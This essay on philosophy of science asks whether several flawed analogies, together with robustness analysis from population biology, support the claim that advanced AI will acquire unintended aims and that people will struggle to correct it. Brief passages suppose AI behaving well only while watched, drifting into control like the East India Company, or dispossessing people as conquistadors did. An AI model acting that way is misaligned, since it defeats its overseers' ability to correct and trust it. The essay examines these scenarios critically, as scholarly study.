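# Combining several flawed analogies to draw conclusions about AI

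## What it means to combine several flawed analogies

An argument by analogy uses a case that people understand fairly well to draw a conclusion about one they understand less well. Such arguments are very common in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that would outperform people at most intellectual work and act for long stretches without supervision. There is no past case of superhuman AI to study, so people draw on natural selection, business corporations, colonial conquest and the training of animals. Each comparison has known flaws, but several seem to suggest that AI systems would pursue aims their makers did not intend and that people would struggle to correct them. Some people conclude that this agreement is itself evidence, beyond what any single comparison provides.

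That inference is older than AI. Philosophers of science since Richard Levins and William Wimsatt have studied a similar kind of reasoning called robustness analysis, checking whether a result holds across models or methods that make different assumptions.

### The parts of an argument by analogy

In an analogy, the known case is the *source*, and the case under discussion (here, advanced AI) is the *target*. In the basic form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives, the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target also has that feature or one like it. The last step, from source to target, is the *transfer*. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, call the result a "candidate inference", a suitably modest term for a proposed fact about the target that nobody has checked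 yet.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that pairs thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence with historical cases, treats the British East India Company as a template for AI systems that people bring in to run logistics, trade or finance. The Company began as a trading firm and ended up with its own army, tax revenue and laws over large parts of India. In this analogy, the Company is the source, the known similarities are a narrow commercial remit and growing control over things that other people depend on, and the feature that transfers is the drift from commerce into government.

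A *disanalogy* is a difference between source and target that may stop the conclusion from carrying over. The Company consisted of people, whom London could recall or put on trial, and an AI system does not. Whether that difference matters depends on what caused the Company's drift. If the cause was control of armies and taxes, an AI system with similar control might drift too, but if it was individual officers' ambition to go home rich, the conclusion seems much less likely to carry over.

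Counting similarities and subtracting differences is not enough to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should infer that congruent line segments do, because the resemblance, though real, has no bearing on that conclusion. Mary Hesse, who wrote an influential account of analogy in science, required a causal link in the source between the shared features and the transferred one. That is probably too strict as a general rule, since it would exclude analogies in mathematics, but it is sensible to ask about such a link in the AI cases.

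People who call a conclusion "plausible" because of an analogy can mean that the analogy makes it more probable, or only that it deserves investigation. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning as well, and then wrote "Let the experiment be made." The analogy gave him a reason to test the idea, and the test could then show whether it was right.

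### The triangulation argument

The four analogies are roughly these. Natural selection favoured creatures that left many descendants, yet it produced humans who use contraception, so a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Corporations are made up of people and exist to serve them, yet they can pursue goals that hardly anyone inside or outside them would endorse. Small expeditions under Cortés and Pizarro took control of far larger societies, so a group with better strategy and tools can dispossess a larger one. Animal trainers can reward behaviour but cannot directly reward motives, so a dog that never steals food in front of its owner may have learned only not to steal while being watched.

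*Triangulation* means supporting a conclusion by showing that several different, imperfect sources lead to it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* is a clear example. Its section on takeover alone covers the colonisation of Australia, the Norman knights, invasive species on islands, the Stuxnet computer worm and the Bolshevik seizure of power, among others. The paper's stated aim in assembling a "broad cross-domain catalog" is to show that worries about superintelligence follow patterns that already exist in the world. The breadth is supposed to add something that a single very good case would lack.

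Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Each analogy gives some support to the same conclusion about AI.
2. The analogies have different flaws.
3. If the conclusion were false, analogies with different flaws would be unlikely to agree on it.
4. Therefore the analogies together give the conclusion more support than any one of them gives it.

An argument that combines several analogies doesn't require any single one to be good, which is a large part of its appeal. If a critic shows that evolution is a poor guide to machine learning, that weakens only one source out of four, and a defender can still point to the other three. This also makes the argument hard to refute, since the usual method of attacking the analogy under discussion isn't enough.

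Combining analogies has some support in textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects eight common guidelines for judging analogies, and the last is that several analogies for the same conclusion make the argument stronger. But the entry also warns that these guidelines are often too vague to help much, and its own formal scheme covers only a single source, even though lawyers, for example, routinely reason from several precedents. The swan example is another reason for caution, because if irrelevant similarities support nothing no matter how many there are, the same is true of irrelevant analogies.

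### Chains and cables

The best-known picture of why many weak arguments might beat one strong one comes from *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), by the American philosopher Charles Peirce. Peirce was attacking Descartes, who had modelled philosophy on mathematical proof, in which each step depends on the one before it. Haack (2020) points out in *From the Chain to the Cable* that Peirce thought philosophers would do far better to copy the successful sciences. He wrote that they should trust to "the multitude and variety" of their arguments, and that their reasoning should resemble a cable and not a chain. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but a cable can be strong however slender its fibres are, provided they are "sufficiently numerous and intimately connected".

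*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) opens with this passage and then corrects it, because Peirce overestimated the reliability of chains of reasoning. When a physical chain breaks at its weakest link, the other links are no longer under tension. In a chain of reasoning, any step may be wrong, so the whole is normally *less* reliable than its weakest step. If each of *m* steps independently has a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that the whole chain holds is (1 − *p*)^*m*. Ten steps that are each 95 per cent reliable give a conclusion that is only about 60 per cent reliable.

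By contrast, several independent routes to the same result make it more certain than its strongest route does alone, provided one good route is enough to support it. The result then loses its support only if every route fails. If each of *m* routes has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of that is *p*^*m*. For example, four independent routes that each fail half the time will all fail together about 6 per cent of the time.

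That 6 per cent cannot be applied directly to the four AI analogies. Wimsatt has derivations in mind, and a derivation that succeeds establishes its result, whereas an analogy that survives every objection only makes its conclusion somewhat more likely. The AI case therefore needs a way to add up partial support. It also needs some check that the analogies are independent, since Wimsatt warns that people who wrongly presume independence end up with illusory robustness, in which agreement looks independent but comes from a shared error.

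### Odds and witnesses

Suppose a van hits a parked car and drives off, and you want to know whether the van was blue. About one in five vans in the town is blue. That is a probability of 20 per cent, or *odds* of 1 to 4, meaning one chance that it was blue for every four that it was not.

A witness says the van was blue. How far this should move you depends on two numbers, the chance that she would say "blue" if the van was blue and the chance that she would say it if the van was not. Say these are 80 per cent and 20 per cent. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 4. The rule for updating is a single multiplication:

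new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The first witness's report multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 4, which gives 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. A second witness, equally reliable, saw the accident from another window and never spoke to the first. She also says "blue", which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A third witness, just as reliable and independent, says the same and raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. Together the three are quite convincing, even though each gets the colour wrong one time in five.

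The result is different if none of the three saw the van and they all read the same newspaper, which printed what one reporter saw. Assume the reporter was exactly as reliable as one of the witnesses above. The first reader who tells you "blue" brings the probability that the van was blue to 50 per cent. The second adds nothing, because once you know what the paper printed, you expect every reader to repeat it, whether the van was blue or white. His likelihood ratio, given what you have already heard, is therefore 1, and the same is true of every later reader. Anyone who treats the three readers as eyewitnesses will put the probability at 94 per cent when the evidence supports only 50.

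The eyewitnesses' reports are *conditionally independent*, unlike the readers'. Once we know whether the van was blue, we learn nothing more about one eyewitness's report from another's. That must hold both if the van was blue and if it was not. Conditional independence can fail even without copying. Suppose the three eyewitnesses stood at separate windows and never talked, but the only light in the street came from a lamp that makes white vans look blue. If the van was white, all three would honestly report that it was blue. Analogies from unrelated fields could go wrong in the same way, even if nobody copied them from one another.

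Multiplying likelihood ratios shows how several weak analogies could together give substantial support to a conclusion about AI, as the triangulation argument proposes. Suppose someone gives the conclusion a 20 per cent probability, and each of four analogies has a weak likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the analogies are conditionally independent, their combined ratio is about 5, and the probability rises to about 56 per cent. If they all repeat the same information, the combined ratio stays at 1.5, and the probability rises only to 27 per cent. These figures are invented, and any real ones would be guesses, because there are no past superhuman AIs from which to estimate how often such analogies are right. But the gap between 27 and 56 per cent shows roughly how much depends on whether the analogies are independent.

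### Where people disagree

Some critics deny that the analogies support the conclusion even weakly. In terms of odds, they think each likelihood ratio is 1, so multiplying them changes nothing. One argument for this view draws on Franklin's experiment. If an analogy can show only that an idea deserves a test, four analogies can show no more than that, and there are no ratios to multiply. Another argument comes from John Norton, a philosopher of science whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. He argues that no general principle justifies inferring further shared properties from known ones, and that each analogical inference depends on particular facts about the target. On that view, conclusions about AI must rest on facts about AI systems, and a fifth historical parallel can't replace those facts. Defenders can still make the weaker claim that the parallels suggest which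 facts to look for.

Analogies with different flaws can also have a flaw in common. Evolution had no designer, corporations have lawyers, conquistadors had horses and steel, and dogs have been bred for thousands of years to live with people. But all four sources involve living creatures with drives of their own, and AI systems are not living creatures. If the conclusion carries over to AI only when AI has something like those drives, the analogies have a *shared assumption*, a claim that several of them need for their conclusion to carry over. If that assumption is false, all the analogies that depend on it fail together.

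The premise that agreement would be unlikely if the conclusion were false also depends on how the analogies were chosen. Suppose an insurer interviews a dozen passers-by about the van and forwards only the three statements that it was blue. With the witnesses described above, each statement that the van was *not* blue should divide the odds by 4, so the nine missing statements could easily reverse the conclusion. Critics of AI analogies similarly complain that people pick comparisons that suit the conclusion they already hold.

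The analogies may also support different conclusions. Evolution and animal training bear mostly on what sort of aims a training process produces. Colonial conquest bears on what happens when a more capable party, which already has its own aims, meets a less capable one. The conclusion that AI systems will acquire unintended aims *and* that people will be unable to stop them is true only if both parts are. If only one or two analogies support each part, the argument is partly a chain of claims, in which the chances of error add up instead of cancelling.

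## Robustness analysis from Levins to model pluralism

Population biologists faced a similar problem in the 1960s. They used mathematical models rather than historical parallels, and they knew that every model was wrong about something. Robustness analysis began as the ecologist Richard Levins's advice on how to work with such models.

### Levins's problem

Richard Levins was trying to combine population genetics and population ecology, which had developed separately. Population geneticists tracked gene frequencies in a single species and usually assumed that its environment never changed. Population ecologists tracked the numbers of several interacting species and ignored evolution. Evidence was growing that population sizes and gene frequencies change on similar timescales, so a good theory had to cover both. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) considered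 a model that included every factor. He guessed that it would take about 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. Even good computers could not solve the equations, and any solution would have been a long algebraic expression that no one could interpret.

Faster computers have removed only one of those obstacles. Levins (1993) wrote in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that the very large models people had since built of epidemics and the world economy did not predict noticeably better than simple ones.

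Biologists simplify their models, and Levins thought this always meant giving up some generality, realism or precision. A model is general if it covers many kinds of system, realistic if its assumptions match the processes at work, and precise if it gives exact predictions. Fishery biologists give up generality. They measure one stock carefully and get testable numbers for that stock alone. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism. They write broad equations that leave out things like time lags, much as they would leave out friction. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models often specified only that a curve rises or falls, and their predictions were comparisons, for example between tropical and temperate species.

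Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober disputed this trade-off in 1993, arguing that adding a term to an equation can improve a model in all three respects at once. Levins agreed that it sometimes can, because a bad model has room to improve in every respect. But he replied that a good model eventually reaches a point where any gain in one respect means a loss in another, since otherwise nobody would ever have a reason to stop adding terms.

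### The intersection of independent lies

Even a loose model contains artificial assumptions, and it's often hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins compared mathematical models with maps. Everyone knows that places that touch on a map touch in reality, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only paper fibres. With a mathematical model, people may not notice when they are studying details of the model that don't correspond to anything in the biology.

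Levins's remedy was to treat the same problem with several models, "each with different simplifications but with a common biological assumption". If the models lead to similar results, he called the shared result a *robust theorem*, one that is relatively free of the details of any single model. He summarized the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

In Levins's slogan, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," each lie is a model that combines something plausible with something false, and the intersection is whatever follows from all the models. If the false parts differ from model to model and the conclusion stays the same, no particular false part is likely to be responsible for it. This is a narrower claim than the slogan suggests, because the models are independent only where they differ, and they all share a common biological assumption. Changing the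 simplifications doesn't test that assumption, and if it is false, the models can all agree on something untrue.

Levins's example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, living under a wide range of conditions. His first model has two distinct habitats and assumes that, as conditions move away from a creature's ideal, its fitness always falls along the same curve. His second lets conditions vary continuously and lets the curve take any shape with a fixed area under it, so a species that does better under some conditions must do worse under others. Both models support the claim, but they calculate what would be best for the population and ignore genetics, and evolution might not produce what is best. Levins therefore built a third model, with one gene in two variants, and found that niches still broadened once the environment varied enough. He chose this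 model to remove an assumption that the first two shared, so its agreement supports the claim much more than agreement from a model chosen at random would.

Levins also described a case where simply counting the models that agreed would have been misleading. Two quite different models, one of a single species and one of many predators and prey, both implied that populations with a higher intrinsic growth rate are smaller on average. Levins traced both results to an assumption that nobody had intended and that may or may not be true of real animals. In each model, a higher growth rate makes a population recover faster when it is small but also crash faster when it is too large. In the single-species model, adding some predation from outside could reverse the result.

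### Wimsatt's extension and his warning

William Wimsatt took the idea from Levins and the psychologist Donald Campbell, and in 1981 he applied it well beyond models. *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) reprints his paper and condenses its definition to say that something is robust if it "remains invariant under a multiplicity of (at least partially) independent derivations". Derivations here include seeing a table and then touching it, finding the same relationship with different experimental procedures, deriving one theorem from different axioms, and measuring a psychological trait with different tests. Wimsatt thought people do all of these to separate what is real from what their methods have produced.

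The senses show why this can work. Sight depends on light and touch on pressure, so most things that mislead sight do not mislead touch. A straight stick looks bent in water, but it feels straight to the touch. Wimsatt remarks that an illusion affecting all our senses consistently would be very rare.

He also wanted people to find out where the agreement stops and why, because otherwise they can discard something real. Astronomers sharpened satellite pictures of Mars by combining many images, so that random noise averaged out and the planet's fixed features stood out. The procedure also erased Mars's moon Deimos, which was in a different place in each image. They recovered Deimos only because they already knew it was there and could adjust the program to look for it.

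Wimsatt asked for "at least partial independence" among the methods. That is vague, and later philosophers have tried to define formally how much independence is enough. Wimsatt's example of illusory robustness is IQ scales, since critics say the tests that supposedly confirm one another are not truly independent. Campbell and Donald Fiske had found a related problem. If psychologists measure several traits by the same method, the scores may correlate because of the method rather than the traits.

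Wimsatt thought that even the best investigators could miss such failures for a long time. He classed robustness analysis as a heuristic, a procedure that takes little effort and usually helps, but guarantees nothing and produces systematic errors, which do not average out as noise does.

### Weisberg's procedure

Levins had given examples of robustness analysis but hardly any general account of it. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, supplied one in four steps:

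1. Collect a varied group of models of the same phenomenon and look for a result that they all give, the *robust property*.
2. Find the structure that the models have in common and that produces this result.
3. Decide what the mathematics stands for in the world.
4. Vary the situation further to find out what breaks the link between the structure and the result. Weisberg calls this stability analysis.

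Robustness analysis produces a robust theorem of the form "other things being equal, if the common structure is present, the robust property will follow". Weisberg's main example is the *Volterra principle*, according to which a pesticide that kills both predators and prey raises the ratio of prey to predators. A farmer who sprays an insect pest along with the insects that eat it may therefore end up with more of the pest.

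The simplest predator-prey model has two equations. *V* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators:

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Prey multiply at rate *r*, and predators catch them at a rate set by *a*. Predators turn captured prey into new predators at rate *b* and die at rate *m*. In this model both populations rise and fall forever, but their long-run averages are easy to find, because they equal the values at which both equations come to zero:

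average predators = *r*/*a*

average prey = *m*/(*ab*)

Oddly, the average number of prey here depends on how fast the predators die, not on how fast the prey breed. Predator numbers hold steady only when there is enough prey for births to replace deaths, so if predators die faster, they need more prey to sustain them. If prey breed faster, the extra prey feed extra predators.

Dividing the first average by the second gives the number of predators per prey animal, which Weisberg writes as *ρ*:

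*ρ* = *rb*/*m*

A general pesticide lowers *r*, because fewer prey survive to breed, and raises *m*. Both changes reduce *ρ*, so there are fewer predators for each prey animal.

That might be a quirk of a very crude model, so the next step is to change it. Real prey run out of food or space, and modellers represent this by multiplying the prey's growth by (1 − *V*/*K*), where *K* is the largest prey population that the environment can support. The endless oscillation now disappears, which shows that it came from the simplifications. The ratio becomes

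*ρ* = (*rb*/*m*)(1 − *V̂*/*K*)

where *V̂* is the equilibrium number of prey, still *m*/(*ab*). The pesticide shrinks the first factor as before. It also raises *V̂*, which shrinks the second, so *ρ* falls again.

A third model accounts for predators getting full. It replaces the catch per predator, *aV*, with *c*(1 − e^(−*aV*/*c*)), which levels off at *c* as the number of prey grows. The formula for *ρ* at equilibrium stays the same, and *V̂* still rises with *m*, though its expression is more complicated. This model can also settle into permanent cycles, which make a full analysis harder because the average need not equal the equilibrium. Weisberg reports that the principle still holds.

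Suppose *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2, with *K* = 1,000 and *c* = 5 where the model uses them. The pesticide lowers *r* to 0.4 and raises *m* to 0.3.

| Model | Prey and predators before | Prey and predators after | Prey per predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 200 and 50 | 300 and 40 | 4.0, rising to 7.5 |
| Limited space for prey | 200 and 40 | 300 and 28 | 5.0, rising to 10.7 |
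| Limited space, and predators get full | 255 and 48 | 458 and 33 | 5.4, rising to 13.8 |

The numbers differ a good deal between models, but the direction is the same in all of them. That fits Levins and MacArthur's choice to give up precision and keep the comparison.

The result comes from the same structure that made the first model look odd. Prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey. The robust theorem is that wherever this structure is present, a general pesticide will, other things being equal, increase prey and decrease predators. Applying this conditional claim to sharks and cod requires showing that they have the structure and that nothing else interferes. Direct observation is the best way to show this, but Weisberg argues that when data are scarce, we can infer that a real system very likely has the structure if a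 sufficiently varied set of models all have it. This seems to me the weakest part of his account, since modellers often put the structure into every model themselves.

### One model or several?

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, tested the principle further. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, use this work to distinguish three kinds of test. Modellers can change a model's numbers, its assumptions, or its whole way of representing the system. Weisberg and Reisman did the last by simulating individual animals instead of writing equations for whole populations, and the principle still held. Houkes and colleagues note that such results are the most valuable, because the models have less in common, but hard to find.

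Even this case is weaker evidence than it appears. Houkes and Vaesen had argued earlier that when an individual-based model failed to show the Volterra principle, the modellers replaced it with a more sophisticated one that did. That can be sensible when developing a new technique, since a simulation that misses a well-understood result may well be faulty. But if modellers keep a model only when it agrees with the expected result, its agreement is no longer evidence for that result.

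In *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, Räz raises a different doubt. He argues that the predator-prey models are really one general model, not several independent ones. The equations above show how this can happen. If *c* is very large, predators never get full and the third model turns into the second. If *K* is also very large, space never runs out and the second turns into the first. The three models are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would be a mistake. This doesn't weaken the theorem itself, and a single general derivation may even explain it better.

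### Why agreement among false models might be worthless

Orzack and Sober's 1993 paper also contains the best-known attack on robustness analysis. Suppose that every model in a set implies some result *R*. Their agreement shows that *R* is true if we know that at least one of the models is true, but not if we know that they are all false or don't know either way. But people use robustness analysis because all their models contain falsehoods. Orzack and Sober concluded that Levins was proposing to confirm claims about nature without observing it, and that his method didn't work.

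For example, ten maps of a flat Earth, with different coastlines and scales, all imply that a ship that keeps sailing west will never get home. An eleventh map of a flat Earth would not make this more likely, because it would share the same false assumption.

They also questioned whether competing models can be independent. If two models give incompatible accounts of the same population, then if one is true, the other must be false, so they are not logically independent. A robust result may also reflect only "something common among the frameworks" (quoted in Houkes and colleagues) rather than something about the world.

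Levins replied that their scheme counts a model as false if any part of it is false, whereas scientists work with models that are partly true. Call the part that all the models share *C*, for core, and the parts that vary *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on (these are assumptions and have nothing to do with the prey numbers above). His argument then runs:

*C* and *V*₁ together imply *R*.

*C* and *V*₂ together imply *R*, and so on through the set.

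So *C*, together with "*V*₁ or *V*₂ or any of the others", implies *R*.

If the list of *V*s covers every admissible possibility, one of them must be true, and *C* alone implies *R*. Usually the list is incomplete, but the wider the range it covers, the more confident we can be that *R* depends on *C* and not on the simplifications. Scientists use observation to choose the core and to test what follows from it. On this view, the aim is to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing, and still understand the system".

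I think this is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. Agreement among the models shows what follows from their shared core, not that the core is true. The ten flat maps pass Levins's test because their conclusion does follow from a flat Earth, and it took observation to show that the Earth is round. Orzack and Sober were right about the strong claim. Levins says he never made it, though it is easy to read it into his slogan about truth at the intersection of lies.

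Suppose, using invented figures, that an ecologist is 90 per cent sure that the models' shared core is true, but only 50 per cent sure that the core leads to the result without help from the simplifications. If the two are independent, the argument has a 45 per cent chance of being sound. Running a varied set of models might raise the second figure to 95 per cent, and so raise the argument's chance to about 86 per cent without any new data. If the ecologist is only 30 per cent sure of the core, the same models raise the chance from 15 per cent to about 29 per cent, and adding more models cannot raise it above 30 per cent.

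Weisberg also denies that robustness analysis confirms anything by itself. In his account, the support comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a kind of mathematics can represent a kind of system. That evidence exists before anyone compares the models. Ecologists have long used coupled differential equations successfully, so when they find that one feature of such equations produces another, they have some reason to expect the same dependence in real populations.

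### The dispute over derivational robustness

Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni gave a more ambitious defence of robustness analysis in 2010, using models from economics. They focused on *derivational robustness*, which a result has if it follows from several different sets of assumptions. As Houkes and colleagues explain, the three separate a model's *substantial assumptions*, which describe the causes at work and have some empirical backing, from its *tractability assumptions*, which make the mathematics manageable. The predator-prey equations, for example, allow a population of 47.5 foxes because restricting populations to whole numbers would make the equations much harder to solve.

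If a result survives when modellers replace one tractability assumption with another, people have less reason to suspect that mathematical convenience produced it, and they should trust it more. This holds only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic and there is no prior reason to think that the different tractability assumptions distort the result in the same way.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova challenged this in 2011, largely on the grounds that the models are not independent. Modellers who vary one assumption have to hold others fixed, or they can't derive anything. Models in the same set therefore always share some assumptions, often including mathematical ones that nobody believes, and the result may depend on those. Changing the entire mathematical framework helps, but the core still has to stay the same, or the models are no longer about the same thing.

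Kuorikoski and his co-authors answered in 2012 that "robustness analysis is about coping with unavoidable falsity rather than finding the truth." They needed the analysis only to remove particular suspicions, which it can do one assumption at a time, without every assumption having to vary. Jonah Schupbach later built a full account around a similar idea, in which each new model is useful if it rules out a rival explanation of the result.

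I think each side is right about different cases. If critics suspect that a result comes from one named simplification, finding the same result in a model without it addresses their concern, even if the models share other assumptions. But if the worry is about a simplification that nobody has noticed or knows how to remove, more models of the same kind don't help. This second worry is probably more serious in a young field, where people have had less time to find out which assumptions matter.

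Philosophers still disagree about how much support a result gains when several models agree on it. Lehtinen (2018), in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, lists Orzack and Sober, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, and Houkes and Vaesen among those who deny that robustness can confirm anything. Wendy Parker, who studies climate models, holds that agreement among models does not by itself justify a significant increase in scientists' confidence. Lehtinen thinks a robust result can gain indirect support if the models that produce it also have other, confirmed results. But Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that robustness analysis on its own is not evidence that a result is true of the world, and that it needs empirical support for the models' main assumptions. They also think that adding more models that agree does not in itself strengthen the case for a result.

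### Model pluralism

Scientists also have reasons other than agreement to keep several models. Levins thought that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models. Some are alternatives for the same phenomenon, and these can produce robust theorems. Others deal with different aspects of a problem, or explain something that another model takes as given. A fishery biologist who wants to predict next year's catch and a theorist who wants to know why some species specialise will use very different models, and there is no reason to expect the two to reach the same conclusion. In *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), Weisberg reads Levins's essay as fundamentally a defence of using multiple idealised models.

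The philosopher Walter Veit defends a stronger version of this view, called *model pluralism*. He argues that scientists need more than one model to reach their goals for almost any aspect of a phenomenon. He concludes that philosophers should study sets of models and their different uses instead of generalising from single models. A set can be useful in this way even if its models share no conclusions.

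Disagreement between models can even be informative. Kevin Zollman modelled how the pattern of communication among scientists affects which of two theories they settle on. As Houkes and colleagues describe, AnneMarie Borg and her co-authors tried and failed to reproduce his findings with a model in which scientists exchange arguments. They then looked for the assumptions responsible, and learned more about when his findings apply than they would have from a successful reproduction.

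A pluralist could likewise use each of the four AI comparisons to answer a different question, and then the comparisons wouldn't need to support one another. But the pluralist couldn't also count them as separate pieces of evidence for the same answer.

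## How agreement among analogies differs from agreement among models

Levins's three models of niche breadth all describe species in an uncertain environment, though they simplify it in different ways. Each of the four AI analogies describes something that really happened, but none of them describes AI.

The weak step in an analogy is usually the transfer to AI. Hardly anyone doubts that humans use contraception or that the East India Company raised an army, though people can argue about why. Robustness analysis is used to rule out the possibility that a simplification in a model produced the result, and nobody suspects this of the fact that humans use contraception.

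In 2017, eight radio telescopes collected the data for the first image of the region around a black hole, M87\*, and no other instrument could check the result. Doboszewski and Elder (2024) explain in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* that astronomers instead analyzed the data with several methods and argued that the image was reliable because it held up across them. All the methods used radio waves from M87\* itself, so one could expose another's mistake about it. A fifth historical parallel for AI doesn't provide this kind of check, because it doesn't start from data that came from a superhuman AI system.

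### What a fact about AI cannot explain

Suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that a public health measure will eradicate a disease. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, points out that even if the measure will work, that doesn't by itself explain why the models agree. They agree in what she calls "model land", and whether the disease disappears from a real country has no influence on their equations. To explain the agreement, we have to add that the models are adequate for determining whether the measure works, and that their adequacy isn't just luck.

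Harris thinks this extra claim is ordinary. If a bathroom scale shows 70 kilograms, the explanation is that the person weighs 70 kilograms *and* the scale works. People rarely mention that the scale works because they have good reason to trust scales.

The condition about luck is there because a model can be right by accident. In one of Harris's examples, a model wrongly assumes that the liver, rather than the kidneys, processes a drug, but still predicts the correct level in the blood. If nothing connects the model's success to how the drug really works, then "the model is adequate" and "the drug reaches this level" are separate claims joined only by an "and", so evidence for one doesn't support the other. Harris uses this argument against Jonah Schupbach's account of robustness, in which agreement supports a hypothesis by ruling out rival explanations.

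The same gap exists with analogies, and it is wider. Humans use contraception whether future AI systems turn out to be perfectly obedient or to have aims their makers did not intend. The observation is equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The triangulation argument depends on the assumption that analogies with different flaws would be unlikely to agree if the conclusion about AI were false. Without some further claim, that assumption is wrong, because the historical facts would be the same.

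The further claim has to be something like Harris's, for example that natural selection is a good guide to what AI training produces, and that this is not luck. A future AI system cannot have influenced human evolution, so the natural explanation is something that evolution and AI training have in common. Perhaps any process that rewards behaviour only partly determines which aims produce it. In that case, people's use of contraception is evidence for this common factor, which is in turn a reason to expect something similar from AI.

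Harris also argues that agreement can be evidence even when nobody can explain it. Climate models represent clouds in conflicting ways, and a scientist may think that at most one of them can be right for the right reasons. She compares this scientist to a detective who knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder. If everyone in the room independently names the same suspect, the witness must have named that suspect too, so the detective should become more confident that the suspect is guilty. In a second room, where everyone has agreed to give the same answer, a second statement adds as little evidence as the second newspaper reader's did.

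The AI analogies don't conflict as the cloud models do, since evolution and the East India Company both happened and both could be good guides. But nobody knows whether a list of past cases contains even one good guide to superhuman AI, whereas the detective in the first room knows that a witness is present. Harris similarly says that before agreement among models can count as evidence, scientists need some idea of what an adequate model might look like and how well their set covers the possibilities.

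### Two ways to connect the sources to AI

One way to supply the missing connection is a *bridging generalisation*, a general claim that the sources support and that would cover AI if it is true and AI lies within its scope. An example is "processes that select for behaviour usually produce agents with aims other than the intended ones". Human evolution and dog training would be past instances of this, and AI training would be another. (Evolution has no intentions, so for that case the wording needs some stretching.)

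The philosopher Trudy Govier thinks that even a single analogy often contains a premise like this. *Arguments By Analogy (And What We Can Learn About Them From Aristotle)* sets out her version, which adds a premise to the basic form: most things with the shared features also have the further feature. The conclusion depends heavily on that premise, which people usually leave unstated.

The alternative is to pool separate arguments. Someone might argue that evolution resembles AI training because both make many small changes and keep whatever scores well. They might also argue that an AI system running a country's logistics resembles the East India Company because other people depend on what each controls. Neither argument depends on the other, and no general law has to cover both. Nappo (2022), in *Confirmation by analogy*, shows how a single analogy could raise the probability of a hypothesis,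 and finds that the analogies that do so closely match the ones that meet Hesse's criteria. If the arguments are conditionally independent and each has a likelihood ratio above 1, their ratios multiply as the eyewitnesses' did.

How much a disanalogy weakens the conclusion depends on how the analogies are combined. Critics say, for instance, that evolution had no designer and AI training does. If the arguments are pooled, this difference weakens only the argument from evolution. If the analogies support a bridging generalisation, it may not weaken the argument. Dog trainers have intentions and evolution doesn't, so if the same pattern appears in both dog training and evolution, the presence of a designer probably doesn't matter much.

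One objection is that all four sources involve living creatures, and AI systems are not alive. A bridging generalisation may hold for everything that selection or reward has shaped, or only for living things. The four sources fit both versions, so they can't show which is true. If it holds only for living things, it doesn't cover AI, and all four sources stop supporting the conclusion at once. With pooled arguments, the critic has to check each one separately. The objection may defeat an argument from a dog's fear of punishment but not one about who controls money and supplies.

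Defenders of the AI analogies can easily switch between pooling separate arguments and appealing to one general pattern. When a critic attacks the evolution analogy, they reply that the other three arguments are unaffected. When a critic asks what conquistadors have to do with software, they reply that all four cases show the same general pattern. Both replies can be reasonable, but anyone who relies on the general pattern has to accept that if it doesn't extend to AI, none of the four cases supports the conclusion.

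When an argument about AI applies a general principle drawn from analogies, extra cases support the principle itself. They make it more probable that the pattern is general, but they don't show that it extends to AI. Once someone accepts the principle and agrees that it covers AI, the conclusion follows, and another example adds nothing to that step. Botting (2018), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, defends this kind of deductive reading against most objections, but he accepts that further analogues seem to have a cumulative force that it would not give them. He is discussing *a priori* analogies, which don't depend on observation.

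### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists have faced a very similar problem and have worked it out in much more detail. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. No one has detected it, because it would be far too weak to pick out against the microwave radiation that fills the universe. Hawking's calculation also traces the radiation back to waves near the edge of the black hole that are so short that the theory he used probably no longer applies to them.

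In 1981 William Unruh noticed that the same mathematics describes sound in a moving fluid. If water drains from a bath faster than sound can travel through it, sound from below the drain can't get back up, much as light can't escape from a black hole. Physicists call such a system a *dumb hole*, in the sense of mute. By Hawking's mathematics, it should give off a faint hiss. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported signs of this effect in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that can behave like a fluid. Other groups have used water tanks or proposed using light pulses and superfluid helium.

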